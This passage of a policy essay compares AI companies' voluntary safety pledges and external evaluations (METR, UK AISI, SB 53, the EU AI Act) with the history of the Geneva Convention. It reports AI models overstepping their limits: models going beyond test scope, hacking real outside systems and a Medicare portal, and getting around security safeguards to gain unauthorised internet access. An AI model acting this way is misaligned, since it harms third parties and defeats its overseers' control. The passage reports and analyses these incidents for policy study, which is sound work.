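The arrangement changed on 15 October, when Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this material and report reasoned conclusions to the public, and they should hold no shares in the company. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

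EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer block the publication of METR's risk analysis.

The first results appeared on 5 November and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. A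 company that sets and revises its own threshold, and also decides whether it has reached that threshold, needs this kind of check.

METR had disagreed with Anthropic before it had such access. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards and widened its access. This is mildly encouraging, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to enter has an obvious reason to go easy on it, just as the Geneva Committee had reason to go easy on governments.

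Closer access also gave METR more information that it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

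Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This creates a problem for any promise that depends on rivals, because the competitors who most need to know whether Anthropic is keeping its word are also the ones it most wants to keep from seeing the evidence. OpenAI and Google can read METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasons for them. They have to trust METR, and they would need a similar body inside every other company before they could compare Anthropic's conduct with that of its rivals.

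#### Other outside checks

More independent evidence has come from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, kept the records and published the results in August, before Anthropic did. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then, and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general releases. The tests therefore show what the model was disposed to do, not how it behaved for ordinary customers.

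The prospect of an outside review can also lead a company to examine itself more closely. By 30 July Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models at work and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real outside system during a security test. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January break-in might well have stayed hidden if staff had not been gathering records for METR.

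### How long disclosure took

Anthropic took about eight months to disclose the January incident because it didn't know about it for most of that time. Its August report also revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. Before it discovered these problems, the company could not have answered accurately if a rival or regulator had asked about them.

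In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and nobody told the Australian government until September. Information Age, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay shows that a victim may not know about a breach. The staff of a shelled hospital knew at once that it had been hit, but the owner of the Medicare portal was not told for months. During that time OpenAI joined other companies in calling for more caution, and Australia could not consider the breach when deciding whether to believe the company.

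### What an authority can demand

By the end of 2026, two American state laws and the European Union's rules gave public authorities some rights to information from AI companies, so the companies no longer fully controlled what outsiders could ask of them. Only the European rules included a right to examine a model.

| Rules | What an authority can demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
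| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, summaries of internal risk assessments, and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Safety frameworks, reports on each model and on serious incidents, further documents on request, and access to the model | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |

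California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

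Under SB 53, a company can now break the law by ignoring its own published policy, which gives a voluntary framework legal force. But the law leaves the content of the policy to the company, so a developer with a vague or easily relaxed framework faces less legal risk. It also gives the state no routine power to enter a company or test a model, so officials mostly read what the developer sends them.

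New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to send the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most advanced models. They also agree to outside evaluation in many cases.

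The stronger powers come from the Act and apply to Meta as well. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the company's software interface or its source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Moynier's critics objected in 1872 that no state would accept such an intrusion on its sovereignty, but a company that wants to sell in Europe has no equivalent ground for refusing.

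These rules would probably not have given Australia an earlier warning. SB 53 was in force in June, but its definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and companies report those incidents to California. Under the European rules, companies report to the AI Office. A foreign government whose systems an AI agent enters still depends on its own laws, or on the company choosing to notify it.

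The American rules may also change. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways than the main bill under discussion and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic was letting evaluators into its offices while proposing a bill that, on his reading, might have left outsiders with fewer legal rights than they had.

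## Which parts of the precedent carry over to AI developers

Laws now cover some of what AI companies promise, but pausing training, guarding models from theft and limiting their use in a company's own research are still mostly voluntary. The record of the 1864 Convention gives some reason to trust promises to do these things, provided the argument doesn't rely on the claim that reciprocity made states comply.

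They can argue instead that a public text changes what people expect of one another. Governments joined the Convention before they had seen anyone keep it, and in 1866 Prussia promised to spare Austrian doctors without any assurance in return. Once the rules were published, a surgeon or a neutral volunteer could point to a breach, and accused governments often denied the act instead of defending it. Morrow and Jo find that treaties strengthen reciprocity by making clear which acts count as violations. Nearly every government eventually joined, and each revision kept the duty to care for enemy wounded.

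Peeler's essay for the Lieber Institute adds a motive that doesn't involve retaliation. Soldiers who are told that they treat prisoners humanely "because that's what makes us different" do so partly to protect a self-image they want others to share. Many people at AI companies probably have a similar motive, and Anthropic uses its reputation for caution to recruit staff.

On this version of the argument, pledges without an inspector only have to hold for long enough, and on enough subjects, for companies and governments to build something stronger, as states did after 1864. This argument is better than the one from reciprocity because it relies on a weaker historical claim. But it still depends on somebody noticing when a company breaks a pledge.

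### Who can see a breach

Breaches of AI safety commitments may be harder to notice than breaches of the Convention. When a hospital was shelled, the people inside witnessed it, and they sometimes came from both armies. If an AI company skips a safety test or guards its model weights poorly, there may be no victim to complain and no incident to dispute.

However, some pledges are much easier to check than others. The table sorts the main ones by who could tell if a company broke them.

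| Who can see a breach | Pledges | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Publishing a safety framework by a deadline; publishing a report with each major model | Whether the document is accurate and complete |
| An invited tester | Letting outsiders test a model before release; letting an auditor check internal controls | Whatever the company does not show the tester |
| Insiders only | Protecting model weights; limiting the use of models inside the company; pausing training | Almost everything, unless staff speak out or evaluators get in |

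Pledges to publish come closest to the red cross flag because compliance is visible. Everyone could see which companies had missed the Paris deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, so anyone can tell if one is late. It also commits the company to disclosing every redaction in the public version, so readers know when something is missing, though not what. But a report published on time can still be wrong, and readers have few ways of finding out.

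An invited tester can learn more, within limits that the company sets. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. If a company agrees to a review and then withholds its model, the reviewer will know. Other invitations are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one company no marks for outside checks on its released models' safeguards. The company had written only that it "may" show vetted testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Those testers or agencies could then read about the safeguards, but couldn't establish that the safeguards worked.

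The White House accord is more specific. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that an outside auditor should assess whether a company's controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board. The directors would then learn of a breach, but the public might not.

Only insiders can see whether some of the most important promises are kept. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day delay after training any model that "advances the frontier". During the delay, it would not use the model in research meant to improve later ones. If an engineer used the model for such research on the tenth day, probably only Anthropic's own records would show it. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier.

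Anthropic's rules make its employees potential witnesses to breaches, like the doctors and volunteers of 1870. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 of them receive the unredacted risk reports. The company also promises not to impose contracts that could stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. But if an investigation confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic has to tell only its board, and telling the public is optional.

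Insiders may also speak too late. Basu mentions a New York Times report from September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By the time the public heard of the warnings, neither rivals nor regulators could act on them.

Giving outsiders closer access could make more pledges checkable. Once METR's staff had desks at Anthropic, an invited tester might have been able to verify the 14-day wait. Technical methods may eventually help too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies more than 20 mechanisms for checking large-scale AI development, but it warns that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part and lists problems that still need research.

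Secrecy is another obstacle. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about agreements between states, notes that monitoring is likely to expose sensitive information. Companies have the same problem, as Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence showed. Until someone solves it, most promises about internal conduct will not meet the first condition for reciprocity, that the other side notices a breach.

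### Who retaliation hurts

A belligerent that caught its enemy breaking a promise could stop protecting the enemy's wounded or prisoners, and so hurt people the enemy government wanted back. In 1917 such pressure led both sides to move prisoners away from the front. If an AI developer responds to a rival's broken promise by cutting its own safeguards, it mainly endangers the public, who belong to neither company.

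The contrast is not complete, because reprisals in war also fell on innocent people, such as captured doctors, and a developer that cuts safeguards may hurt its rival by releasing its next model sooner and taking the rival's customers. But competitors have reason to speed up whether or not anyone has broken a pledge, so a careless company can expect much the same treatment however it behaves and has little reason to reform.

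*Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity that help classify the companies' clauses about competitors. Obligational reciprocity limits a rule to parties that have accepted matching commitments, as the general participation clause of 1906 did. Observational reciprocity lets a party suspend a rule after the other side breaks it, as France threatened to do in 1870. OpenAI's right to relax a safeguard when a rival releases a dangerous model is closer to observational reciprocity, although it applies even if the rival never promised anything.

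Anthropic's current policy is closer to the first kind, with one helpful difference. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from more modest safeguards, which it keeps even if competitors do less, and will add stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

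The most demanding of these promises may never take effect. If all competitors at the most advanced level can make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic will delay its own work until it can do the same. But the promise doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make that case. Anthropic also needs "strong evidence" about all of them, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to decide. A less demanding promise applies even if only one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

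A company can also respond to a breach without weakening its own safeguards:

- **Publicity.** A company can publish what it knows about a rival's breach. This puts nobody in danger, but readers may discount an accusation from a competitor, as they had reason to discount French and German charges in 1870. It also works best on clear promises. Williams and Freund argue that breaking the old pledge to pause would have drawn far more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits high risk and releasing the model anyway.
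- **Refusing cooperation.** The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could exclude a company that broke its word. They should probably not cut it off from warnings about new dangers, because the public would suffer again. Industries are also reluctant to use this penalty, as the record of Responsible Care suggests.
- **Asking for regulation.** A law would bind the careless company directly. Williams and Freund, writing months before Amodei proposed his bill, thought Anthropic should campaign harder for one, since by its own account no company can solve the problem alone. Legislation is slow, however, and a company may ask for rules that suit itself.

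Publicity and regulation are better substitutes for reprisals than weakening safeguards. Both depend on evidence that other people will believe, so they are most useful against breaches that outsiders can already see.

### Costs, timing and permanent harm

An army gave up very little by sparing an enemy surgeon. Anthropic's November announcement gives some idea of what an AI company gives up when it shows restraint. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, out of the teams that build its models.

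Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market next opened. This supports the view that companies exaggerate how much caution harms their business, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and weekend rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic may have contributed to the rise. A delay that the company can time for itself also does it less harm than one that a fixed rule imposes at a bad moment.

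Anthropic's written commitments are firmest where they cost the least. Williams and Freund note that the company still promises to maintain its existing security measures. It now only recommends, for the whole industry, the much more expensive protection against theft by the most capable states.

The number of future rounds also matters. In the simple model of reciprocity, if rivals catch one breach in four, a party benefits from keeping a promise only if it expects at least five rounds. If each round is a major new model and one appears every three months, five rounds take about a year. A company that expects self-improving AI to decide the race sooner than that has little reason to fear retaliation. The temptation to break a promise may also grow, because the last steps towards such a system could be worth far more than the early ones. In that case, good conduct in 2024 is weak evidence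 of how a company will behave at the end of the race.

AI companies don't know when their race will end, or whether it will have a clear end. This uncertainty helps to sustain cooperation, and so does the prospect of facing courts, customers and employees for many years. But a company that expected an overwhelming lead might think these groups would have little power over it.

The two arrangements differ most in how much failure is tolerable. An army that spared 95 hospitals out of 100 would have done a great deal of good. A good average record is not enough for AI companies when one lapse could be catastrophic. If six companies each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a safeguard that prevents a catastrophe, and their chances are independent, the chance that all six keep it is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74 per cent.

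Most failures so far have been small enough to learn from. Lotz reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The delay is encouraging, but OpenAI could respond only because it had noticed the failure and the damage was limited. The next failure might go unnoticed or do more damage.

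### Parties that can rewrite their own rules

States bound themselves to a text that none of them could change alone. The *Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded in Armies* has no procedure for leaving, and its ten articles stayed the same for 42 years. Anthropic, by contrast, issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at the company. A new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

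Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Other changes narrowed the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard had to withstand.

Anthropic's July 2026 version changed the threshold for automated AI research. A model no longer crosses it if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without speeding up, which is plausible. But crossing the threshold also triggers the company's firmest promise of outside review, which applies when its public report omits important information. The new definition therefore also changes when Anthropic must let reviewers in.

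Williams and Freund give the best defence of frequent revision. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason to avoid the declaration. A strict rule that rewards concealment may be worse than a looser one that a company follows openly. They also think it better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper and break it. These are good reasons for Anthropic to revise its policy, but they don't help a rival decide whether to rely on it.

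In one respect, a company ought to be a more reliable party than a state. *Order within anarchy* finds that the laws of war depend partly on how well armies control their soldiers, and a company has far fewer people to control than an army. But AI companies also have to control their models, which sometimes exceed their instructions. The White House accord calls on companies to ensure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. A company could make that promise sincerely and still break it, much as a government could ratify the Convention and still have soldiers who looted hospitals.

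*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building agents that refuse any instruction that would violate a chosen treaty. If this worked, a state would have forces that could not carry out an unlawful order, which no army had in 1870. The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private companies for later work. It also requires developers to make models follow rules reliably, which these incidents show they can't yet do.

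### What kind of consent a pledge is

AI pledges most resemble the precedent in their formal consent. The companies signed dated texts, and under the White House accord they committed to the measures whether or not Congress makes them law. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* attributes compliance to agreements that legally bind states because they have publicly accepted them. AI pledges are also public, but signing one does not by itself create a legal duty. The nearest parallel is the unratified Additional Articles, which France and Prussia still agreed to apply in 1870, so a text without legal force can be useful when the parties want it to be.

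Acceptance through conduct is harder to find. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023. Most of them also signed the Seoul commitments, which required a framework, so their conduct mainly shows that they kept an express promise. A company that had signed nothing but followed a framework to its own disadvantage would be a better example.

Late accession to the Convention has a closer parallel among AI developers. Apple joined the White House commitments a year after the first companies, and Wang and colleagues note that it had already launched its own AI product by then. Similarly, some governments joined the Convention when they expected a war. Apple may have signed because the subject had become relevant to its business, and the date doesn't show that it first waited to see others keep their promises.

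### What carries over

#### Moving first

Anthropic's delay in November was a first move like Prussia's in 1866. It was surprising because in February the company had dropped its pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nine months later, the company delayed training without waiting for anyone else. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic finds it easier to pause than to promise to pause. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so the delay and the 14-day wait were not yet part of it.

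It is less clear that the delay led any other developer to join. OpenAI's leaders published an essay later the same day proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But OpenAI had already delayed training in September because of an incident of its own.

Moving first can also pull rivals in the wrong direction. Amodei thinks a company sets a better example when it leads, but concedes that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Since Amodei also accepts that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the better example is worth the faster race. He has a point, and it suggests judging a first move by whether it slows the leader down. The November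 delay does slow the leader down, at least for six weeks.

#### Visible signs of compliance

The AI counterpart of the red cross is a dated public commitment that outsiders can compare with the result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one. In February 2026 the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic announced in October that it had succeeded, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

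This is much more specific than most of the promises made in 2023. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed. The armies of 1870 similarly learned that an armband was of little use until someone controlled who wore it. Anthropic's policy does require an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were good.

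Wang and colleagues recommend that a pledge specify what evidence would show that a company has kept it. They suggest that companies might then report what they have done on each promise six months after signing. Such reports would have made many of the 2023 commitments easier to judge, if outsiders could have verified the reports.

#### Open accession

Most members of the Convention joined after 1864, and the Seoul commitments have also added signatories over time. Open membership matters more for AI than it did for field hospitals, because one careless developer can endanger everyone. Yet all six companies that signed the White House accord are American, so an agreement among them alone leaves out Chinese developers.

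A long list of members can also mislead. Responsible Care attracted chemical firms with worse emissions than their competitors, and several companies signed at Seoul without ever publishing a framework. Wang and colleagues recommend separate commitments for different kinds of company, because a single text suits some signatories badly. The White House commitments, for example, included stronger security for model weights, even though some signatories largely don't build models. Governments could list a company only after it has published what the pledge requires, so that joining would prove at least one act of compliance.

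#### Revision after failures

States learned from the war of 1870 that they needed identity papers and better training, and from the First World War that they needed inspections. AI companies revise their commitments faster. Anthropic (2026) said the third version of its policy was based on more than two years' experience of what had and had not worked. The White House accord's promise about hacking followed a series of hacks by models.

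Being able to revise commitments quickly is an advantage, because AI developers may not have decades to learn. But after 1870 states mostly revised the Convention by adding duties, and they had to agree on the new text together. A company that finds a promise too burdensome can drop it without anyone else's agreement. Williams and Freund fear that other developers will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

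The 1906 treaty offers a partial remedy, since it required states to give a year's notice before leaving. A company could promise to give several months' public notice before weakening any of its rules. A year may be too long in a field that changes this quickly, but even three months would give employees, rivals and governments time to object.
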